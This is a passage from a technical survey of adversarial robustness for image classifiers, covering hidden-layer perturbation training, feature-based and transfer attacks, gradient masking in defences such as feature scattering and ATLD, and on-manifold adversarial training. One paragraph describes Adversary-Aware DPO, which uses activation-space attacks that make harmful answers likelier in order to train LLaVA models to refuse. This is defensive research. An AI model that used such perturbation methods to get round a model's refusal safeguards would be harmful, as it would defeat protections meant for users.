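| FGSM-CKPT | 89.32% | 39.38% | 121 | 0.09% | 5.26% |
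| FGSM-RS | 90.76% | 0.44% | 100 | 0.00% | 8.41% |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 | 0.00% | 6.63% |

SLAT took just over a quarter of the time of PGD training on all three datasets. Its robust accuracy was lower than PGD's by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was about a point higher than PGD's on CIFAR-10 and almost the same on the other two. GradAlign's robust accuracy was one to two points higher than SLAT's on all three datasets, but it took more than twice as long.

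SLAT mainly makes FGSM training more reliable. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard deviation across runs was 9.38 points for plain FGSM and 0.16 for SLAT. The average for plain FGSM is consistent with two of three runs collapsing to zero and the third reaching about 20%, which would be slightly better than PGD training. Training length also matters, since Park and Lee reproduced the published robustness of FGSM-RS with its original schedule, but the network collapsed when they extended training to 30 epochs.

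Ablations on CIFAR-10 suggest that the hidden-layer perturbations matter. FGSM with its step reduced by a tenth and no hidden perturbations had an accuracy of 3.09% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Adding the hidden perturbations to FGSM-RS raised its accuracy under this attack from 3.90% to 44.95%, and SLAT reached 47.06%. No version used random noise in the hidden layers, so it is unclear how much the direction of the perturbation matters. In pixel space, noise can be enough to prevent the collapse in robustness. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds strong noise to the image before the FGSM step. It avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, was about as robust as GradAlign or better, and trained three times faster.

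Park and Lee also checked for gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, SLAT's accuracy was 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 3.0-point drop for the PGD-trained network. They then compared the class scores under FGSM with those under a variant that takes a random step first. The scores would differ greatly if the loss curved sharply near the image, but the difference stayed small during SLAT training compared with FGSM training. Plots of the loss along the adversarial direction were almost straight. These checks make serious gradient masking unlikely.

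### Why early layers matter

Park and Lee also changed which hidden layers they perturbed. Every version in the table perturbs the pixels too.

| Hidden layers perturbed | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 and conv2 (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| conv3 and conv4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

Perturbing only the two deepest groups did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing all four layers prevented it but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 point. Park and Lee suggest that perturbing too many layers over-regularises the network.

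They conjecture that the loss mainly needs to be linear as a function of early activations. The part of the network from an early layer to the output contains all the later parts, so linearity there would cover more of the network. But the part from the pixels to the output contains the whole network, and FGSM training already perturbs the pixels. The conjecture does not explain why perturbing only the pixels fails while also perturbing conv1 and conv2 succeeds. The experiment also used the same step of 8/255 in every layer, whatever the scale of its activations, and did not perturb any of the groups alone.

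*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the collapse, suggests another reason. Lin and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a budget of 16/255. During the collapse, the early layers changed first and most. The largest singular values of their filters nearly tripled, so these layers began to amplify a few patterns strongly. When Lin and colleagues removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network, accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points and accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Removing large weights from the last layers had less effect. They concluded that the early layers had learned a shortcut that defeats FGSM without making the network robust.

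The depth results make sense if SLAT networks would otherwise learn the same shortcut. Perturbing the outputs of conv1 and conv2 interferes with the signal while it is still passing through the early layers, and a perturbation after conv3 or conv4 comes too late for that. Nobody has tested this explanation on SLAT itself, and 2.65% is a very small recovery.

Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results from a fairly deep layer, which seems to contradict the depth experiment. However, they attacked the pixels with PGD and started from a robust network, so there was no collapse to prevent.

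### Faster training with pixels alone

Pixel methods have since closed most of the gap that SLAT left. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods, not including SLAT, under identical conditions. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
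| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |

NuAT and LIET are single-step methods that perturb only the image. They come within half a point of PGD in about 40% of its training time. These figures are not directly comparable with Park and Lee's because the network, the schedule and the use of weight averaging differ. FGSM does much better here than in Park and Lee's experiments because Pan and Yao kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy under PGD, before any collapse.

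Pan's own method resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with no collapse in four runs. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.25 points more robust than multi-step training, with roughly half the compute.

Methods that do well at 8/255 can fail at larger budgets. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports that NuAT and several other methods did well at 8/255 but lost nearly all their robustness at 16/255. Park and Lee found that SLAT lost robustness more slowly than other FGSM-based methods as the budget grew, but Lin and colleagues count SLAT among the methods that either collapse under stronger attacks or need much more computation.

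### An adapter for a frozen network

SLAT still updates every weight in the network, which takes a lot of computation for a large pretrained model. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) froze the pretrained network, which they call the backbone, and trained only a small module inserted between two of its layers.

For each batch, ten-step PGD perturbs the activations of an early layer to make the backbone misclassify the images. The adapter sits at a later layer and receives both the clean and the perturbed activations. During training, it consists of two variational autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a code and reconstruct it. One is trained to extract robust features, which give the correct class with or without the attack. The other is trained to extract fragile features, which give the correct class on clean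 images and the backbone's wrong answer under attack. Another loss pulls the robust features of clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the fragile ones. After training, only the autoencoder for robust features is kept.

The perturbation budget is proportional to the average size of the activations in the batch. Wu and colleagues chose the proportion at the first layer by measuring how far pixel attacks moved the activations there.

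On a Wide ResNet 28-10, ordinary PGD training took 1.862 seconds per batch. Freezing the backbone and training the adapter with pixel perturbations took 1.187 seconds. Perturbing the third layer instead of the pixels reduced this to 0.444 seconds, so about half of the total saving comes from perturbing a hidden layer and the rest from freezing the backbone. For DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 86.4 million weights, the finished adapter adds 7.85 million weights and about 8% more computation per image.

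The robustness results depend on whether the attacker can see the adapter. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an adapter had an accuracy of 92.8% under AutoAttack when the attacker could see only the backbone. When the attacker could also see the adapter, accuracy fell to 2.5%, so the adapter gave this non-robust network almost no protection unless it was kept secret.

Even the results with a hidden adapter give reason for caution. When training included pixel perturbations, accuracy rose from 94.3% on clean images to 97.9% under PGD, although an attack should lower it. The adapter had probably learned to recognise perturbations aimed at the backbone and to infer the correct class from them, much as a collapsed network does with FGSM images.

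The adapter looks more useful on a backbone that is already robust. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks in which the attacker had full access to the model. The last backbone in the table was adversarially trained with images from a diffusion model.

| Backbone | Clean, without and with adapter | PGD, without and with | AutoAttack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5%, 93.8% | 0%, 5.3% | 0%, 2.5% |
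| PGD-trained | 85.7%, 84.1% | 56.0%, 53.6% | 48.4%, 51.6% |
| Trained with generated images | 92.9%, 92.1% | 74.7%, 73.7% | 67.9%, 72.2% |

For both robust backbones, the adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three to four points but lowered it under PGD. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, so a real gain in robustness should normally appear under both. Variational autoencoders usually sample their codes at random, and if the adapter still does this after training, standard AutoAttack is less reliable. An attack designed for the adapter would be a better test.

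Wu and colleagues also claim that the adapter avoids robust overfitting, the slow loss of test robustness late in training. It showed no sign of robust overfitting after 50 epochs, but in their comparison run with TRADES, robust overfitting began only after epoch 105.

Wu and colleagues ran a depth test similar to Park and Lee's. They hid the adapter from the attacker and used the same relative budget at each layer. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 92.9% after training on first-layer perturbations, 67.5% for the second layer and 37.8% for the third. They argue that early perturbations do more damage because more layers amplify them. But in their main experiments, accuracy was 92.8% when they perturbed the third layer with a relative step 3.5 times the one they chose for the first. Much of the apparent effect of depth therefore came from the budget. The same could be true of SLAT, which used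 a step of 8/255 at every depth.

On ImageNet, DeiT-B with an adapter reached 80.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.8% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained transformer with 304 million weights reached 83.9% on clean images and 69.8% under attack. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the attacker could see the adapter in this test. If the attacker had full access, the 70.8% is hard to believe, given the CIFAR-10 results for an ordinary backbone.

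### Vision-language models

Researchers have also perturbed the activations of models that take both images and text. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of LLaVA, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They used PGD to search for a change to either the pixels or the joint image-text activations that made a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to make a safe answer more likely despite the change. Perturbing activations covers both kinds of input and avoids a slow search over possible words. The researchers used only 200 harmful image-text pairs, and 500 ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities. Almost every attack they tested succeeded less often against the resulting models than against models protected by the other methods compared.

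Adversarial training of the image encoders in such models still mostly alters pixels. The usual target is CLIP, which maps images and texts into a shared space. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the standard approach as fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on images with adversarial pixel changes. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a CLIP model from scratch on adversarially altered images from the web, then used adversarial images again when training a LLaVA model on top of it. They report that the CLIP model was about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier models. Unlike the adapter, this approach makes the backbone itself robust, which takes far more computation.

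## Choosing pixel changes by their effect on hidden features

An attacker who perturbs a hidden layer directly can create activations that no image within the pixel budget would cause. Several methods avoid this by changing only the pixels, using the hidden layers to choose the changes. The attacks of this kind rival PGD and sometimes succeed where it fails. Two of the three training methods produced networks that looked far more robust than Mądry's but proved less robust when retested. It is unknown how well networks trained with the third resist strong attacks.

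### Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues, who trained networks against hidden-layer perturbations with LAT, also used fragile hidden layers to find adversarial images. Their Latent Attack repeats two searches:

1. PGD perturbs the activations at a chosen layer, within that layer's budget, to raise the loss. The result is a target for the second search.
2. Gradient steps on the pixels, within the pixel budget, bring the image's activations as close as possible to the target.

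Each round starts from the image that the last round produced.

The first search doesn't take the pixel budget into account, so it may set a target that no allowed pixel change can produce. In the earlier two-pixel example, h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂, the pixel budget is 0.1 and the margin is 0.55 before the attack. Suppose the margin changes by the same amount as h₁ + h₂. With a hidden budget of 0.3, the first search lowers both activations by 0.3, which would make the margin −0.05. No allowed pixel change can do this. The allowed change that comes closest to the target, in Euclidean distance, lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.08. It shifts the activations by (−0.22, −0.26) and leaves a margin of 0.07. The best pixel attack also lowers x₁ by 0.1 but raises x₂ by the full 0.1, which reduces the margin to 0.05. Repeating the searches can make up for this difference. A second round sets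 a target further away in the same direction, and the closest allowed pixel change is then the best pixel attack.

The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under each attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 |

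Latent Attack was clearly stronger only on MNIST. On the other two datasets it matched a short PGD run, and a longer run would probably have beaten it. In the LAT experiments, increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of a very similar CIFAR-10 network from 47.12% to 46.19%.

These results are for the best layer on each dataset, which was layer 1 for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and layer 2 for CIFAR-10, counting the image as layer 0. Direct perturbations did the most damage much deeper in the network. If pixel changes could exploit that deep weakness, targeting deeper layers should have produced stronger attacks, but it didn't. This suggests that much of the weakness can't be exploited through pixel changes, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the second search is also harder when it has to work through more layers.

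### Attacking through extra classifiers

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses hidden layers without setting a target. The attacker leaves the defended network unchanged and trains small classifiers, each predicting the image's class from one hidden layer's activations. A pixel attack can then raise the loss of one of these classifiers instead of the network's own loss.

In the simplest version, PGD attacks a single extra classifier. Yu and colleagues tried this on an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet with pictures of aeroplanes. Attacking the 17th convolutional layer disturbed its activations, the disturbance grew in later layers, and the network's final answer was wrong. They then ran 100 steps of the attack against seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD. Images made by attacking an early layer often fooled the whole network too, and some of the defences failed badly.

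The full LAFEAT attack adds momentum, a schedule for the step size, a different loss function and a separate attempt at each wrong class. It matched the best result on a public leaderboard for attacks on the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. Using hidden features therefore made the attack competitive against a defence that had already held up well, but did not reveal a large new weakness.

Yu and colleagues concluded that a network's hidden features can be sensitive to the pixels even where its output loss looks flat. However, Croce and Hein had already broken four of the seven defences with AutoAttack, which doesn't use hidden features:

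| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The extra classifiers may help mainly because they give the attacker a new loss. A defence can distort the gradients of the network's own loss, but it has no influence on how the attacker trains another classifier. If so, PGD failed because it followed the wrong loss, and using hidden features was one of several ways to replace it.

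### Transfer between networks

Hidden features are also useful when the attacker cannot see the target network. Adversarial images made on one network often fool others, which researchers call transfer, but the images may rely too heavily on details of the network used to make them. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, start with an existing adversarial image x′ and adjust it to increase its effect on one hidden layer. One way to do this is to look for a new image x″ that maximises

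(h(x″) − h(x)) · (h(x′) − h(x))

The second factor, which serves as a guide, is the shift in activations that the original attack caused. The product is large when the new shift is long and points in roughly the same direction as the original one.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) reports that its attack substantially increased transfer at certain layers, compared with the attacks that supplied the starting images. The attacker could also choose a nearly optimal layer without testing any images on the target. According to *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), larger disturbances in the middle layers generally lead to better transfer.

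The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the guide is the direction (1, 0). A shift of (4, 3) scores 4 and a shift of (3.5, 0) scores 3.5, so the attack picks the first, although much of it is at right angles to the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found that such deviations can weaken the attack. Their method drops the fixed guide and looks, in a single optimisation, for a shift that is both large and in a harmful direction.

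The way networks group classes may help explain why these attacks work. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) removed or replaced the nonlinear parts of robust networks and found a clear hierarchy of clusters in the simplified networks. If hidden layers already group images by class, an attack that moves an image from one group to another leaves the later layers with little evidence for the correct class. Networks trained on the same classes might form similar groups, which would help the attack transfer between them. This evidence is indirect, because the clusters were found in simplified versions of robust networks, which are not the networks that transfer attacks usually target.

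### Manifold adversarial training

Training methods based on hidden features look for a pixel change that moves the features a long way, then train the network on the altered image. Most choose the change without using the label. *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, manifold adversarial training, which extends virtual adversarial training from a network's predicted probabilities to its hidden features.

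Zhang and colleagues model the features in the last hidden layer as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. Each distribution has a centre and a spread, which the algorithm updates during training. An image's features can then be described by how well they fit each class. The method searches for the pixel change δ, limited in the 2-norm, that most changes this description. In simplified form, training then minimises

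classification loss + λ₁ (K_output + K_hidden) + λ₂ C

K_output measures how much δ changes the predicted probabilities, and K_hidden measures how much it changes the Gaussian description. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. C is small when the features lie close to the centre of their class, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

K_hidden is never negative and equals zero when δ is zero, so its gradient at δ = 0 is also zero and FGSM would have no direction to follow. The algorithm instead estimates the direction in which K_hidden curves upwards most sharply. One round of estimation is enough in practice, so each update takes two forward and two backward passes, as in FGSM training.

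The method improved accuracy on clean images. The table gives test errors, including those from two experiments in which most training images had no labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Virtual adversarial training | Manifold adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.10% | 0.72% | 0.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.76% | 5.81% | 4.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 14.82% | 12.85% |
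| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 5.77% | 4.90% |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from K_hidden. Pulling features towards their class centres helps by itself. An earlier method that does only this had an error of 0.86% on MNIST. Testing virtual adversarial training combined with this pull would have isolated the effect of K_hidden, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Zhang and colleagues attacked the pixels with FGSM and a 2-norm attack, and their networks did best in every comparison except one, in which networks trained with FGSM resisted FGSM better. The method's resistance to strong attacks is unknown, because they did not use PGD and Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation did not include the method.

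### Feature scattering

Zhang and Wang (2019) aimed directly at robustness in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. They were concerned about label leaking, where the perturbation depends so closely on the correct label that the network can infer the label from it. They also argued that ordinary attacks distort the overall structure of the data because they treat each image separately and push it towards the current decision boundary. Their method chooses perturbations for a whole batch together, without using labels.

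Let f(x) be the network's output for an image just before the final conversion to probabilities. The distance between a clean image xᵢ and an altered image x′ⱼ is one minus the cosine of the angle between f(xᵢ) and f(x′ⱼ). For a batch of n images, the method compares the two sets of features with an optimal-transport distance:

D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

c is the cosine distance, and Tᵢⱼ is the amount of clean image i's weight that the calculation matches to altered image j. Each clean image and each altered image has a total weight of 1/n. D is the lowest average distance any such matching can achieve.

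Suppose a batch contains two images, A and B. The altered A is 0.5 from the clean A and 0.2 from the clean B, while the altered B is 0.6 from the clean B and 0.3 from the clean A. Matching each altered image to its own clean version gives an average distance of 0.55, and matching each to the other clean image gives 0.25. D is the smaller average, 0.25, so to raise it the attack has to move the features away from all the clean images in the batch.

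For each batch, the algorithm starts from random points within the pixel budget, takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of D, and trains the network on the resulting images with their correct labels. Zhang and Wang also used strong label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

D is a flawed measure for finding harmful perturbations. If an attack gave a cat image the features of a dog image in the same batch and gave the dog image the cat's features, the network would misclassify both. But D would be zero, because a crosswise matching would pair identical features. D can also be high when features move far but every image stays in its correct class.

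The method nevertheless looked much better than ordinary adversarial training in the original tests on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wang attacked the networks using 100-step PGD with the usual loss and with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. They also compared different ways of choosing the perturbations, keeping the other settings the same. The network from Mądry and colleagues in the first row is a separate baseline.

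| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, usual loss | PGD, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | 85.7% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Random | 95.3% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Chosen with the correct label | 86.9% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Features, each image matched to itself | 87.4% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Features, optimal transport | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

Optimal transport appeared to raise accuracy by at least ten percentage points under both attacks, compared with matching each image to its own altered version. Results were also good on other datasets, including CIFAR-100, where accuracy under the CW attack was 30.6%, against 23.0% for Mądry's method.

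### Why PGD missed the weakness

AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 36.64%, about seven points below that of the Mądry network that Croce and Hein tested. The separate attacks gave very different results:

| Attack | Feature scattering | Mądry |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| Auto-PGD, rescaling-proof loss, no target | 48.96% | 46.03% |
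| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, rescaling-proof loss, targeted | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

On the feature-scattering network, the gradient-free Square Attack found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the usual loss, which suggests gradient masking. The attacks that exposed the weakness most clearly tried to make the network choose each wrong class in turn. For Mądry's network, the choice of loss and target made little difference.

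Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, explain how an attack can fail even when the gradients are not zero or random. To cause an error, an attack must raise the highest wrong score above the correct one. It can raise the wrong score or lower the correct one, but these may require opposite pixel changes.

Suppose raising a pixel by one small unit lowers the correct class's score by 3 and the wrong class's score by 1. The gap narrows by 2, so PGD raises the pixel. If the correct score soon stops falling, PGD gets stuck while the image is still classified correctly. An attack that tried only to increase the wrong score would have lowered the pixel instead. That would have widened the gap at first, but the wrong score might then have risen above the correct one.

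The Margin Decomposition attack follows only one of the two scores in its first 20 steps, switching between them from one restart to the next, and follows the gap between them in the remaining 80. The feature-scattering network's accuracy was 69.35% under PGD and 42.16% under this attack. An ensemble that included the attack and a targeted version of it lowered accuracy to 36.25%, slightly below the accuracy under AutoAttack.

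Ma and colleagues identified label smoothing as one cause. It encourages the network to give all wrong classes similar scores, which makes the gradients of those scores small, so the correct score dominates the attack. They tested this by training networks with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
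| Mądry's PGD training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Mądry's PGD training, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing added almost six points to the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD without making it more robust. Feature scattering's drop from 69.35% to 42.16% is much larger, so label smoothing alone probably does not explain it. The way the method chooses perturbations may also distort the gradients. If so, the apparent benefit of optimal transport in Zhang and Wang's comparison could come partly or wholly from more gradient masking. Testing their other versions with AutoAttack would show whether it does.

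### Training with latent distributions

In *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that feature scattering takes too little of the data into account because it compares only the images in one batch. Their method, adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), replaces the transport distance with a second network, called a discriminator, which estimates whether features from the classifier's last hidden layer come from a clean or an altered image. The discriminator trains on the whole dataset over time, so its estimates reflect more than the current batch.

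Three parts of the system train against each other. The discriminator learns to separate the features of altered images from those of clean ones, and also to predict their class. The attack changes the pixels to make the features as easy as possible for the discriminator to recognize as altered. The classifier learns to label the altered images correctly while making their features hard to distinguish from clean ones. As in feature scattering, the attack uses no labels and the training uses strong label smoothing.

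Qian and colleagues also added a correction at test time. Before classifying an image, the system adjusts its pixels so that the discriminator scores its features as cleaner. They reported 65.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in tests that included AutoAttack.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured 12.6% accuracy under attack with the correction. Without it, the classifier had scored 65.40% under a 100-step CW attack, but they reduced this to 7.7% using Auto-PGD with the usual and targeted losses. The correction therefore added about five points to a network with very little robustness, and made each prediction take four times as long.

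The original evaluation had tested the complete system on attack images made using other networks. Croce and colleagues found that images made using Qian's own classifier fooled the system less often than images made using a separate, adversarially trained network. Normally the defended classifier would produce the more effective images, so this suggested that its gradients were misleading. Because the correction is a single differentiable step, they computed gradients through it and attacked the whole system directly, with 100 restarts.

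A later version of Qian and colleagues' paper reports 70.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 90.78% on clean images. It also includes attacks on the classifier and discriminator together, but these were no stronger than attacks on the classifier alone. Accuracy was 80.31% under the joint 20-step PGD attack and 79.82% under the ordinary one. Croce and colleagues advise that an attack adapted to a defence should do better than one that is not, so the joint attacks do little to answer Croce and colleagues' own tests. Another warning sign is that, on SVHN, one version of the system was more accurate on images altered by FGSM (89.07%) than on clean images (85.85%).

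Large movements in feature space are more useful for attacks than for training. An attacker can try a perturbation that moves the hidden features far and check whether the network misclassifies the image, so a failed attempt wastes only computation. During training, an ineffective perturbation takes the place of a harmful one that the network needed to learn from. PGD training avoids this by choosing perturbations to increase the same classification loss that it then trains the network to minimise.

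## Perturbing the latent code of a generative model

Changing the latent code of a generative model produces another realistic image, such as the same digit with a thicker stroke. A pixel attack usually adds a faint pattern of noise instead, even when the attacker chooses the changes by their effect on hidden features. Training on images made by changing the latent code has made classifiers more accurate when the generator fits the data well, but it has left them with almost no protection against pixel attacks.

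### The manifold assumption

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Pictures of a letter vary in far fewer ways. A program that draws an "A" in a fixed font can shift it in two directions, shear it in two directions, scale it and rotate it. Six numbers then determine the picture, and the possible pictures form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. The manifold assumption is that realistic images also lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Lin and colleagues note that researchers use "manifold" loosely here, since the set may not meet the mathematical definition.

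Nobody knows this set exactly for photographs or handwriting, so researchers approximate it with two networks. An encoder maps an image x to a short latent code z, and a decoder G maps the code back to an image. Stutz and colleagues used VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network. They trained the decoder to reproduce the original pixels and to fool a discriminator, a third network that distinguishes real images from decoded ones. The training loss also keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution, so that codes sampled from it decode to plausible images.

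The assumption suggests an explanation for adversarial examples. A classifier trains only on images from the manifold, so nothing constrains its predictions elsewhere, and a small step off the manifold can cause a wrong one.

### Keeping the true label

An attack on the manifold must also leave the true label unchanged. In symbols, with p for the true distribution of images and labels, Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y is an altered image x̃ with

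f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

The classifier f is wrong about x̃, although y is still its most probable label. To look for such an image, PGD changes the code z by an amount ζ within a budget η. On-manifold adversarial training puts this search inside the usual min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(G(z + ζ)), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, and the generator stays fixed. Latent adversarial training, by contrast, perturbs the classifier's activations. Manifold adversarial training, a 2018 method with a similar name, perturbs pixels.

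The formula does not enforce the condition on the label, and nobody can check it directly because p is unknown. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that a decoder for fives should produce only fives. They also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes and reduced η from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate. Some altered images still changed class, and a classifier trained on them was slightly less accurate than one trained the ordinary way.

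### The angle between pixel attacks and the manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS so that they would know the manifold exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. The code consists of the class, the font and the six transformation values, and the drawing program serves as a perfect decoder. They also used VAE-GANs to approximate the manifolds of three real datasets: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female).

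They first attacked the pixels of FONTS images and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image. The adversarial images were therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original images, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result.

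They also gave a theoretical reason. If a well-trained classifier has almost zero loss at every point of the manifold near x, moving along the manifold does not change the loss. The gradient then has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold at a right angle.

However, a random perturbation would leave the manifold at nearly the same angle. In a space of D dimensions, a random direction has, on average, only k/D of its squared length in a given k-dimensional subspace. With six dimensions out of 784, the share is 0.8% and the angle is about 85 degrees. With 50, as in the EMNIST test, the angle is about 75 degrees. The measurements show that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but the angle alone is not evidence that they point away from it more than random perturbations do.

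Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the image manifold on CIFAR-10. They trained an autoencoder, changed each number in an image's code slightly, and recorded how the decoded image moved. These movements span the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold at that image. Adversarial perturbations against a VGG network made angles of 57 to 81 degrees with the tangent space, with a mean of 74. At 74 degrees, about 8% of a perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold.

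Yi and colleagues argue that the part of an adversarial perturbation pointing away from the manifold distorts the classifier's decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy. In their method, TART, the classifier trains on an adversarial image only if the perturbation's component along the manifold is above the median for the batch. Otherwise, it trains on the original. They report that TART raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness, and that training takes 1.24 times as long. But training on unaltered images half the time tends to raise clean accuracy anyway, so testing their explanation would require comparing TART with altering a random half of each batch.

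### On-manifold errors and test error

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four datasets, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On FONTS, the on-manifold examples were transformed letters. On Fashion-MNIST, one change removed the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, many of the altered faces looked unrealistic because the VAE-GANs fitted the data poorly.

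They argue that resistance to these examples is essentially the same as generalisation, or accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the true distribution could have produced, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary test error close to a known image. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network. As the number of training images grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were further from real errors.

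If the argument is right, on-manifold adversarial training should also improve clean accuracy, since it trains the classifier on realistic images that it still gets wrong. It improved accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, and the gain remained when a VAE-GAN replaced the exact decoder. The gain was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and smaller again on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds are harder to approximate.

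Another version used no generator, and the attack instead chose a shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each training image. On FONTS this is equivalent to on-manifold training, because these transformations define the manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST it restored the gain lost with the imperfect VAE-GANs. It also did better there than random transformations of the same kind, and random changes to the latent code were not effective, so the search for harmful changes mattered.

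Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded about as often when networks were trained on more images, even though test error fell. Only networks with adversarial training on pixels showed a clear relation between test error and the success rate of pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture and training method, better generalisation does not reduce robustness. Their fully connected networks could hardly have shown a reduction, however, because pixel attacks on them succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every size of training set.

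### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Stutz and colleagues were responding to claims that a classifier cannot be both robust and accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. Stutz and colleagues object that these models differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not show what happens when one kind of network becomes more accurate.

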